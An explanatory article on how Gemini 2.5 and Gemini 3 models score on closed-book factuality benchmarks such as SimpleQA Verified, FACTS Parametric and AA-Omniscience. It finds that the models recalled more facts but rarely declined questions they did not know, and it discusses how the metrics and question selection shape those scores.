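# Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3: more facts recalled from memory, but wrong answers to most questions they did not know

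## Questions answered from memory and how they are scored

Gemini is Google's family of large language models, the kind of AI system that chatbots run on. These models learn facts, such as capital cities and chemical constants, from the enormous body of text they are trained on. In November 2025, the newly released Gemini 3 Pro recalled more facts correctly than any other model on AA-Omniscience, a test run by Artificial Analysis, an independent company that benchmarks AI models. But when it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times in ten, even though the testers had told it that admitting ignorance was better.

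### Closed-book questions

A closed-book question is one that a model must answer from memory, without a search engine, other tools or a document to consult. One example is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", to which the answer is Michio Sugeno. It comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI published in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). To answer such questions, a model can use only its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. The facts stored in the weights are usually called parametric knowledge, because weights are a kind of parameter.

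Wei and colleagues wanted each question to have exactly one indisputable answer. Their question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because the answer could be Chicago or a law firm, so they had to specify "which city" or "which company". The answer also had to stay the same over time and be available by the end of 2023, so that a model with newer training data had no advantage.

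*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) instead favours recent facts, which could hurt a model whose training data stopped early. This can't explain much of Gemini 3 Pro's results, because the model's knowledge ends in January 2025 (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, 2025) and, by the paper's own count, under 2% of the questions first became answerable in 2025.

Testing memory is still useful even though most chatbots can now search the web. With search switched on, the award question mostly tests the search engine and the model's reading, so a right answer reveals little about what the weights contain. Jackson and colleagues add some practical reasons. Searches take time and cost money, and a model with a good memory needs fewer of them. Searching well also takes knowledge, because a model that misreads an acronym will look up the wrong thing. Finally, a model has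 to decide when to search, and if it misjudges what it knows, it will search when it does not need to and fail to search when it does. This last reason applies most directly to Gemini, because a model that treats its guesses as knowledge has no reason to look anything up.

### Four grades

A second language model, the grader, compares each of the thousands of replies with a reference answer and puts it in one of four classes. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the classes with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8.

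- Correct: the reply contains the reference answer or something equivalent, here "24.8".
- Partly correct: the reply is accurate and nearly complete but at the wrong level of detail, here "25".
- Wrong: the reply contradicts the reference answer or differs from it in meaning, here "28.0".
- Not attempted: the reply gives no answer, because the model pleads ignorance or asks for more context. Another word for this is abstention.

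The lines between grades are less clear than the coke example suggests. Under the grader's instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference is 28, because it gives more detail than necessary. Software versions must match exactly, so "1.5" is wrong when the reference is 1.5.0. A reply that admits ignorance and then suggests two names, one of them right, is graded as not attempted.

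SimpleQA's rules differ again. There is no "partly correct" grade, and a reply that contradicts the reference answer is wrong even if the model hedges. Such cases are probably too rare to change a score much, but they are a good reason not to give much weight to a one-point gap between two models.

### Six measures from four counts

Suppose a model is asked $N = 100$ questions. It answers $c = 50$ correctly, $p = 5$ partly correctly and $i = 30$ incorrectly, and it abstains from the other $a = 15$.

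| Measure | Formula | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $c / N$ | 50/100 = 50% |
| Attempt rate | $(c + p + i) / N$ | 85/100 = 85% |
| Accuracy among attempted questions | $c / (c + p + i)$ | 50/85 ≈ 59% |
| Hallucination rate | $i / (p + i + a)$ | 30/50 = 60% |
| Overall wrong share | $i / N$ | 30/100 = 30% |
| Omniscience Index | $100 \cdot (c - i) / N$ | 100 × 20/100 = 20 |

Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly, like an exam mark. The attempt rate is the share it tries to answer, and a partly correct reply counts as an attempt. (Jackson and colleagues do not state this, but the lowest attempt rate they found, 42%, and the highest refusal rate, 58%, add up to 100%, which leaves no separate category for partly correct replies.) Accuracy among attempted questions is what users experience if they notice only the replies that contain an answer. Wei and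 colleagues call it "correct given attempted" and combine it with plain accuracy into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two. The invented model's F-score is about 54%.

The hallucination rate counts only the questions a model did not get fully right, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to them instead of declining or giving a partial answer. The invented model had 50 such questions and answered 30 of them wrongly, so its rate is 60%. This rate is the easiest of the six to misread. "Hallucination" is the field's word for a false or unsupported output, so 60% sounds like the share of the model's answers that were false. That share is 35%, because 30 of its 85 answers were wrong.

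The overall wrong share and the hallucination rate can therefore differ widely for the same model, as they do here (30% and 60%). The overall wrong share shows how often a question gets a false answer, while the hallucination rate shows how the model behaves when it doesn't know the answer.

Here, "hallucination rate" always means the formula in the table. Other tests use the term for other quantities, such as the share of attempted answers that are wrong. Jackson and colleagues distinguish their approach from that of *HalluLens* (2025), which they describe as measuring contradictions with a model's input or training data.

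The Omniscience Index is AA-Omniscience's main score. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and a partial answer or an abstention leaves the score unchanged, so the index runs from −100 to 100. The idea comes from Wei and colleagues, who suggested subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer but did not specify its size. Jackson and colleagues set the penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer. Artificial Analysis calls the index Net Score in version 1.1 of the test.

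A model can score zero on the index either by being wrong exactly as often as it is right or by declining every question, which would make it useless. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have come fourth among the 36 they tested. No real model came close to doing this, but accuracy should still be reported next to the index to distinguish the two cases.

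### Knowing a fact and knowing whether one knows it

Here, a model "knows" a fact if it can produce the right answer from its weights. The word implies nothing about inner experience. Accuracy is an imperfect estimate of how much a model knows, because lucky guesses raise it and needless abstentions lower it.

Accuracy does not measure whether a model can distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. Suppose two more invented models each answer 50 out of 100 questions correctly. The first declines the other 50, and the second answers them all wrongly. Their accuracy is identical, but the first has a hallucination rate of 0% and an index of 50, while the second has a hallucination rate of 100% and an index of 0. A user can rely on every answer the first model gives, but half of the second model's answers are wrong and nothing on the screen shows which.

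Well before Gemini 3, some real models answered more questions correctly than others but also had higher hallucination rates. In 2024, Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SimpleQA. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 28.9% for Claude. But GPT-4o declined to answer only 1% of the questions, while Claude declined 35%. By the formula in the table, GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 98% and Claude's was 51%.

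The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong, which probably inflated GPT-4o's number of wrong answers as well. That filter alone seems unlikely to explain a 34-point gap in how often the two models declined to answer.

A high hallucination rate can come from at least two different faults. The model may have poor knowledge-awareness, meaning that it cannot tell the questions it would answer correctly from the ones it would get wrong. Or it may be able to tell quite well but have a low answering threshold, which is the minimum chance of being right at which a model will answer instead of declining. A model with a threshold of 5% will give answers that are almost certainly wrong. A model may also repeat a falsehood from its training text, which is a stored error and not really a guess. The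 four grades cannot separate these cases, because a wrong answer gets the same grade whatever caused it.

Separating them requires some measure of confidence. Wei and colleagues tried two: they asked models to state, as a percentage, how sure they were of each answer, and they asked the same question 100 times to see whether the answers a model gave more often were also more often right. A model is perfectly calibrated if the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time, and likewise at every other level. All the models they tested fell short of this, consistently overstating their confidence. But higher confidence went with higher accuracy on both measures, so these models had at least some information about the limits of their own knowledge, including the ones that almost never declined to answer.

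Artificial Analysis now scores knowledge and restraint separately in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of version 5.0 of the index, and the non-hallucination rate makes up another 5%, according to the machine-learning researcher Raschka in *AA Intelligence Index*.

### The Gemini models and their dates

Google releases most generations of Gemini in more than one size. Pro models are larger, and Flash models are faster and cheaper. A "preview" is a version that the public can use before Google declares it stable. Gemini 3 Pro never left preview. Google shut it down on 9 March 2026 and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so developers can no longer rerun a test on the original through Google's interface.

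The dates below, up to Gemini 4 Argon, come from Google's log of changes to that interface. For Carbon, the list gives the date of general release, from *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Google had announced the model on 28 October 2026 in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), but *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) reported that only selected cybersecurity defenders had access at first. Within eight days of the general release, Google introduced two cheaper models in the same family, Hydrogen on 12 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*) and Neon on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*).

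- Gemini 2.5 Pro: experimental version 25 March 2025, stable version 17 June 2025
- Gemini 2.5 Flash: stable version 17 June 2025
- Gemini 3 Pro: preview 18 November 2025
- Gemini 3 Flash: preview 17 December 2025
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: preview 19 February 2026
- Gemini 3.5 Flash: 19 May 2026
- Gemini 3.6 Flash: 21 July 2026
- Gemini 3.7 Flash: 13 August 2026
- Gemini 3.8 Flash: 2 September 2026
- Gemini 4 Argon: 13 October 2026
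- Gemini 4 Carbon: 10 November 2026

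## How many more facts Gemini recalled from 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 55% of the questions correctly on *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), Google's main test of recall, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 72%. Haas, Yona and colleagues built the test by cutting OpenAI's SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions and correcting some of those they kept. They work at Google, and a Google model then came first on the test, so how much the rise means depends partly on how they chose the questions.

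### SimpleQA and its faults

OpenAI's question writers worked in pairs. One wrote a question and an answer and linked to a page that supported the answer. The other answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept a question only if the two answers agreed and the sources came from at least two websites.

As a further check, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the finished questions. The grader marked 56 answers wrong. The team read all 56 and attributed 28 to problems with the question or its reference answer, and the rest to mistakes by the grader or the third person. Some questions had two right answers. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. The team estimated the test's error rate at about 3%. The questions were hard for the models of the time. OpenAI's o1-preview, the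 best of the eight they tried, got 42.7% right.

Haas and colleagues also found wrong answers in SimpleQA, but much of their criticism concerns the choice of questions. Nearly 3% of the test, 119 questions, asks when Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that had learned those dates would score almost three points higher than one that had not. Other clusters cover the codes of Indian transport offices and episodes of *South Park*. Haas and colleagues suspect that the question writers' incentives led them to write many versions of the same question. Dates make up 33% of the answers and people's names 24%, and the topics lean heavily towards science and technology.

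### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas and colleagues recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score, the combined measure that Wei and colleagues introduced, after each step of the filtering.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Start with SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Drop questions close in meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Drop questions close in wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
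| Drop questions whose sources restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Drop or correct non-numeric answers with conflicting sources | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Drop numeric answers with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Drop the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies not to train on their pages. Haas and colleagues removed all 809 questions that relied on a site restricting Google, OpenAI or Anthropic's crawlers in this way, regardless of the questions' quality. Such a site might be one of very few places where a model could have read an obscure fact.

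The new test accepts a range of values for most numeric answers, which fixed a defect in SimpleQA's grading. SimpleQA's grader had instructions to accept a number only if it was right to the last significant figure. One question asks how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the reference answer is 2,111,578. A model that answered 2,111,532 got no credit, although it was off by only 46. The new test accepts anything between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157. The margin is about 5% for numbers above 10,000 and about 1% for most medium-sized ones, but small counts, such as the number of games a player appeared in, must still match exactly. The ranges alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.9 points.

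Haas and colleagues also wanted the test to stay difficult. When they had to choose among similar questions or cut questions from an overrepresented category, they preferred to keep those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. They then discarded 73 more questions that the leading models all got right. The earlier cleaning had made the test easier, and this last cut lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4 to 55.6, almost exactly where it started. The score therefore depends on how many easy questions they left in. It is mainly useful for comparing models, and a score of 55% doesn't mean that a model can answer 55% of ordinary factual questions.

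Those comparisons may also be slightly off, because choosing questions that certain models miss lowers the scores of those models and probably of closely related ones. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 all scored between 3.5 and 4.4 points lower on the new test than on the old one, more than chance would explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose predecessor was also used to select questions, lost only 1.4 points, which could be chance. A bias of this size matters when two companies' models have similar scores, but much less when comparing one Gemini model with the next.

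A search for questions that all models miss will also collect questions with wrong reference answers, because nearly every model is marked wrong on those. That may be why Haas and colleagues had to remove 145 of the 1,218 questions left after balancing (12%) for ambiguity or conflicting sources, when Wei and colleagues had estimated an error rate of about 3% for SimpleQA as a whole.

### The Gemini 2.5 models rarely declined

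The results below are from September 2025. The models had no search or other tools, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded their answers. Flash-Lite is the cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family, and o3 is an OpenAI model released before GPT-5.

| Model | Accuracy | Attempt rate | Accuracy among attempted | F-score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 98.9% | 55.9% | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 94.6% | 53.8% | 52.3 |
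| o3 | 51.6% | 99.3% | 52.0% | 51.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 35.5% | 54.1% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 96.9% | 28.7% | 28.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 10.2% | 84.0% | 12.1% | 11.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, and it answered 436 of the 1,000 questions wrongly and declined only 11. So two months before AA-Omniscience appeared, Google's own figures already showed that its best model almost never declined to answer when it did not know. o3 declined even less often.

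Claude Opus 4 declined 645 questions and answered 163 wrongly. When it did answer, it was right nearly as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it chose which questions to answer, so this does not show that the two models know equally much. The share of all questions it answered correctly, 19.2%, is not a fair estimate of its knowledge either, because it declined so many. F1 is supposed to balance the two measures, but it puts Claude Opus 4 level with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave 691 wrong answers.

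### The rise to 72.1%

When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that it had an accuracy of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34.9% for GPT-5.1 and 29.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro answered 176 more of the 1,000 questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a test of that size, the choice of questions could shift each score by about three points either way, which is too little to explain the gain.

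The 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro is lower than the 55.3% that Haas and colleagues had published two months earlier, a difference of eight questions that Google does not explain. A fresh run of the test could easily produce that difference, since a model does not give the same answers every time, but this is a guess. With either figure, the rise is about 17 or 18 points.

The lead over other companies' models is harder to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37 points higher than GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model, but only about 20 points higher than OpenAI's best result, because o3 and GPT-5 had both scored above 50% in September. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low score also reflects how often it declined to answer. In the research organisation Epoch AI's own runs of the test, reported on its page *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the questions when given only the question, while Gemini 3.1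 Pro declined 2%.

Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has told models in every question that this is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI retired its older scores, and the new ones come closer to measuring memory alone. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports a score of 74% for that model, compared with 47% for an Anthropic model released in the same month, so the gap between the two companies was not just due to a difference in willingness to guess.

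Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro months before the instruction changed, and the model has no score under the new one. The cheaper models that followed scored 67% and 66%, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Flash* and *Gemini 3.5 Flash*. These scores are no longer close to the top of Epoch AI's list, where the best model now scores 94%.

Google's launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, called the 72.1% "great progress on factual accuracy" and described the model as highly reliable. The model did recall more facts, but that does not make it reliable, because a model that scores 72.1% and almost never declines to answer gets more than a quarter of the questions wrong. Google was franker in its developer documentation, where Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* page warns that the model "may occasionally guess when information is missing".

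### FACTS Parametric

Google has a second closed-book test, FACTS Parametric, with 2,104 questions, half public and half private. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of four tests in a suite. The other three cover images, web search and answers based on a supplied document.

The questions are based on things many users wanted to know, and some read like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown" (Corpus Christi, Texas). Cheng and colleagues picked the least common topics, because popular ones tend to be easy. They also required Wikipedia to support every answer. Developers almost certainly train their models on Wikipedia, so a model that misses one of these questions was probably trained on the answer but did not retain it.

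To find hard questions, the team first had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft answers using a search engine, and kept only the questions for which a Wikipedia page in the search results supported the draft. Then five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, answered from memory, and the team kept only the questions that all five got wrong. Finally, three human annotators checked each question and its answer.

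Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 63.2% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 76.4%, each with a margin of error of about two points. The share of questions a model declined to answer, recorded as the test's "hedging rate", was 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 13.3% for GPT-5 and 29.9% for Claude Opus 4.1.

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), the blog post that announced the tests, describes this as a 35% reduction in the error rate. That roughly matches the results if every question the model did not answer correctly counts as an error, since that share fell from 36.8% to 23.6%, a cut of about 36%. Gemini made fewer errors because it recalled more facts, not because it had become more careful. When it lacked the answer, it declined about as rarely as before.

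Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers used to select the questions and graded each final reply three times. It might have graded Gemini models too leniently, but Cheng and colleagues compared its grades with those of a panel that also included o3 and xAI's Grok 4, and got the same ranking of models. Bias in the selection is harder to rule out, because the method favours facts that Gemini can find with a search engine. But any such advantage should have helped Gemini 2.5 Pro at least as much as Gemini 3 Pro, so it is a poor explanation for the improvement between them.

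### Could Gemini 3 Pro have memorised the test?

OpenAI put SimpleQA's questions and answers online in late 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge runs to January 2025, so its training text could have included the test. If so, some of its right answers would show only that it had seen the published answers, a problem testers call contamination. The cleaned version of the test published in 2025 did not prevent this, because it mostly reused the same questions.

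In the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind mentions removing duplicates, unsafe material and low-quality text from the training data. It does not mention removing test questions, although the list only gives examples. Epoch AI suspects contamination on this same test in Qwen3-Max-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but raises no such suspicion about Gemini.

Contamination might account for a few of the points that Gemini 3 Pro gained on SimpleQA Verified, but it can hardly account for most of them, because the model improved nearly as much on questions that it could not have found online. Google published the public half of FACTS Parametric on 9 December 2025, three weeks after it released Gemini 3 Pro, and kept the other half private. Gemini 3 Pro gained 13 points on FACTS Parametric, compared with almost 18 on SimpleQA Verified. As a share of the questions that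 Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed to get right, the gains were 36% on FACTS Parametric and 39% on SimpleQA Verified.

This argument is not conclusive, because Google wrote FACTS Parametric and could have trained Gemini on its questions. There is no sign that it did, but nobody outside the company can check.

AA-Omniscience is better evidence because Artificial Analysis wrote it independently of Google and keeps most of the questions private. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 14 points higher than that of Grok 4, previously the most accurate model on the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been no more accurate than Grok 4, so accuracy rose by at least 14 points from 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro on this test too.

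A milder version of the objection is that a company could raise its scores on both SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric by training harder on Wikipedia, which would be legitimate but would leave the model no better informed about anything else. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, and it supports every answer in FACTS Parametric. Artificial Analysis took the questions in AA-Omniscience from academic and industry sources in fields such as law, medicine and engineering, so a large gain there suggests that Gemini 3 Pro's memory improved well beyond encyclopedia trivia.

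### What might have caused the gain

Gemini 2.5 Pro already attempted 98.9% of the questions on SimpleQA Verified, so Gemini 3 Pro's higher score did not come from guessing more often. Answering all the remaining questions correctly would have added only 1.1 points to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. More recent training data is also an unlikely cause, since SimpleQA has no questions about anything after 2023.

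Better reasoning, in the sense of working out an answer, can explain only part of the gain. Haas and colleagues classified 3.7% of their questions as needing reasoning, such as a calculation with two dates, and 7.3% as needing several steps. Together these make up at most 11% of the test, but accuracy rose by 17.6 points. Thinking for longer might also help a model recall a single fact, which these percentages would not capture.

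Google has disclosed little about why Gemini 3 Pro recalls more facts than 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind credits changes to the architecture (the design of the network) with improving performance over earlier models, but this refers to performance in general, not recall. It also states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modified version of an earlier model, so Google could have changed almost anything between the two, including the size, the training text or the length of training.

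The most popular guess is that Gemini 3 Pro recalls more facts because of its size. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis took the model's high accuracy as a sign that it is very large. More weights give a model more room to store facts. Gemini 3 Pro is a "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its weights for each piece of text, so its developers can add weights without raising the cost of each answer proportionally. The Gemini 2.5 results fit this idea, as accuracy rose from 10.2% for Flash-Lite to 27.8% for Flash and 55.3% for Pro.

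Even so, this is conjecture. Google has not published the number of weights in Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Size alone also may not explain why Gemini 3 Flash, the cheaper model, scored 67% in Epoch AI's run, well above the 55% of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The instruction to guess cannot explain much of that gap, because Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely declined to answer. Either Gemini 3 Flash is larger than its name and price suggest, or Google found a way to fit more facts into a model of a given size.

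Better training text could help a model recall more facts. Google might have repeated reference works more often, filtered out more junk or generated new text that restates the same facts in different ways. The model card confirms that the training data included AI-generated text, but it gives no amounts and no comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this too is conjecture.

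## How often Gemini answered wrongly when it did not know

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro almost never declined a question on Google's own tests. Even on AA-Omniscience, where models were invited to admit ignorance and penalised for wrong answers, the two Gemini models gave a wrong answer to about 88% of the questions they did not get right.

### Where the questions came from

Version 1 of AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields because they account for 44% of US wages, already use language models heavily and depend on precise facts.

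An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions. It took facts from official documentation and other well-regarded publications and turned each into a question with a short, exact answer, such as a name, a date or a number. It then revised or discarded questions that were ambiguous, too easy or too similar to others. People reviewed the output, but the paper gives no figure for how many questions they checked.

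One early draft question was about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Several cases would fit, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. It dropped a question about how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at a given price because it could not make the question unambiguous. It also dropped one about the date the Python 3.13 documentation last changed, because that would test knowledge of a web page rather than of Python.

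Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer. They tested each question on models from several companies and used the results to keep the set hard. They published 600 questions and kept the rest private. Gemini 3 Pro is unlikely to have trained on even the public questions, because they came out two days before the model did.

### The instruction and the grader

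The instructions gave each model the topic and told it to reply with only the answer. They also told it to say so if it did not know or needed more context or tools, because that was better than answering wrongly.

The paper's main text describes this as telling models to answer only if they are confident, but the actual prompt, in the appendix, is weaker. It does not mention confidence or the point lost for a wrong answer, and it does not specify whether being 30% sure of an answer counts as knowing it. Jackson and colleagues report no results without the instruction, so it is unclear how much difference it made.

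The grader was a September 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on. Its instructions are partly inconsistent. Extra detail is supposed to make a reply only partly correct, but one example accepts an acronym with its full form when the reference answer is the acronym alone. Numbers are supposed to match to the last significant figure, but another example accepts 1.75 as a person's height when the reference answer is 1.73 metres. These inconsistencies could move a few replies between correct, partly correct and wrong, but they should have little effect on whether the grader detects that a model has declined to answer, which matters more here.

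Jackson and colleagues put the questions to each model once. To check that one pass was enough, they ran a sample of models ten times and found that the index had a standard deviation below 0.005. That would be implausibly small on a scale from −100 to 100, so they presumably measured it on a scale from −1 to 1. In that case, a repeat run typically shifts the published index by half a point or less.

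### Results in late 2025

Artificial Analysis announced the first results on 16 November 2025 and added the Gemini 3 models as Google released them. "High" in the table is a setting that makes a model reason longer before answering.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | above Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | above 0 |
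| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% or less | 88% | below 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% or less | 88% | below 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 39% or less | 51% | just above 0 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |

Most of these figures come from Artificial Analysis's paper and announcements. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy and index, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate, come from The Decoder's report on the same results. GPT-5's index follows from its accuracy and hallucination rate.

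The Decoder also gives GPT-5's hallucination rate, 81%, as that of GPT-5.1. The correct rate for GPT-5.1 is 51%, as Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* (2025) reports. The mistake makes Gemini 3 Pro look only slightly more prone to guessing than OpenAI's newest model, when the gap was 37 points. It also hides a 30-point drop in the hallucination rate from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, which came out about three months later and recalled nearly as many facts. A company could evidently make a model much more willing to decline to answer without losing most of its knowledge.

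Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 14 points higher than that of any earlier model, but its index was only 8 points higher than that of Claude 4.1 Opus. Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 3 Pro - Everything you need to know* (2025) attributes the smaller lead on the index to the model's high hallucination rate. According to The Decoder, the company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro covered more facts than its predecessor but was just as likely to give a wrong answer instead of admitting uncertainty. (An equal rate does not mean an equal number of wrong answers, since the newer model had fewer questions left to get wrong.)

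A month later, Artificial Analysis reached a similar conclusion about the cheaper model. *Gemini 3 Flash - Everything you need to know* (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy of any model the company had tested. It attributed the model's high score to greater knowledge, not to less hallucination.

The 91% for Gemini 3 Flash attracted some press coverage. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* rightly warned readers that it did not mean 91% of the model's answers were false. But the article wrongly described the test as covering situations where there is no correct answer in the training data or no definitive public source. Every question in AA-Omniscience came from a published source, so a correct answer normally existed when Gemini 3 Flash answered wrongly.

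Gemini's high hallucination rate was not unusual. In Artificial Analysis's March 2026 results, about 40 entries had higher rates than Gemini 3 Pro. Most were small or less accurate models, and the highest rate, 99%, belonged to Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google. OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, had a rate of 87%, and both its rate and its accuracy were close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly than any of these models, but it still almost never declined to answer.

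### The rate depended on the version and on thinking time

The rate also varied between versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash in the March 2026 list. The "Gemini 2.5 Flash" with a rate near 88% was the September 2025 preview. The original version had a rate of 71% when it reasoned before answering and 93% when it did not. In the September version, the rates were 89% and 88%, so reasoning made little difference to the rate. With reasoning, the updated model recalled more facts than the original, with an accuracy of 29% compared with 25%.

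Reasoning also made a large difference to GPT-5.1, whose hallucination rate was 90% without reasoning and 51% on the high setting. Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate instead rose from 85% on its low setting to 91% on its high setting, while its accuracy rose from 47% to 56%. Longer thinking helped it recall more facts, but did not make it more likely to decline to answer when it failed to find the right one.

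One possible explanation is that a model that thinks for longer finds a plausible answer to more questions and gives it. The published figures cannot confirm this because they don't include the models' reasoning. They do show that Gemini 3 Pro's failure to admit ignorance was not caused by too little time to think.

### A Google grader and an OpenAI question writer

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the replies, including those from Google's own models, so the grades may be biased in Google's favor. Jackson and colleagues chose it because its grades agreed with human graders' more closely than those of GPT-5 or two open-weight models did. But they do not report how close the agreement was, or whether it was equally close for every company's replies.

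If the grader favoured Gemini, the reported hallucination rate is probably too low, because a lenient grader marks some wrong answers as correct. Favouritism could therefore have inflated Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, but it is a poor explanation for the 88% hallucination rate.

The difference between Gemini and Claude also depends mainly on whether a reply contains an answer at all, which is usually easy to judge. On SimpleQA Verified, which an OpenAI model graded, Gemini 2.5 Pro's results give a hallucination rate of 98% (436 of 447), even higher than on AA-Omniscience.

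GPT-5 wrote and filtered all the questions, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording might suit models from the GPT-5 family. If so, the advantage was small, since GPT-5 was no more accurate than Grok 4, and Gemini 3 Pro beat both by 14 points. The wording might have lowered Gemini's accuracy, but there is no clear reason why it would stop Gemini from saying it did not know. It also does not easily explain why two generations of Gemini had the same rate, since both were asked the same questions.

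### Questions chosen because models fail them

As on SimpleQA Verified, choosing hard questions lowers every model's accuracy and therefore its score on the index, so a score of 13 was enough for first place.

The filter's effect on the hallucination rate is less obvious, because it depends on which hard questions remain. Removing questions a model would have answered correctly does not change its rate. Some questions are hard because the fact is obscure, and a model can detect that it has no answer. Others are hard because a wrong answer is more familiar than the right one, and models may give that wrong answer without any sign of uncertainty. If the filter favoured the second kind, AA-Omniscience would overstate how often models guess elsewhere.

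Jackson and colleagues do not describe the filter in enough detail to rule this out. They caution that their division of models into more and less reliable ones might not hold for questions of a different difficulty. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the US, the UK and other English-speaking countries.

All the models were asked the same questions, though, and Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of 48%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model with an accuracy of only 16%, had a rate of 26%. These models would also have been prone to giving familiar wrong answers. The filter could have raised the 88% somewhat, but it can hardly explain a gap of 40 points or more.

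### No room for a hedge

In an ordinary chat, an unsure model can say that the answer is probably 1987 but that the user should check. AA-Omniscience asked for just the answer, so a bare "1987" may hide doubt that Gemini would have expressed in a full sentence. The hallucination rate overstates the risk of being misled for users who see such doubt.

Gemini could still have admitted ignorance before guessing without penalty, because such replies counted as not attempted. Other models given the same instruction declined to answer far more often.

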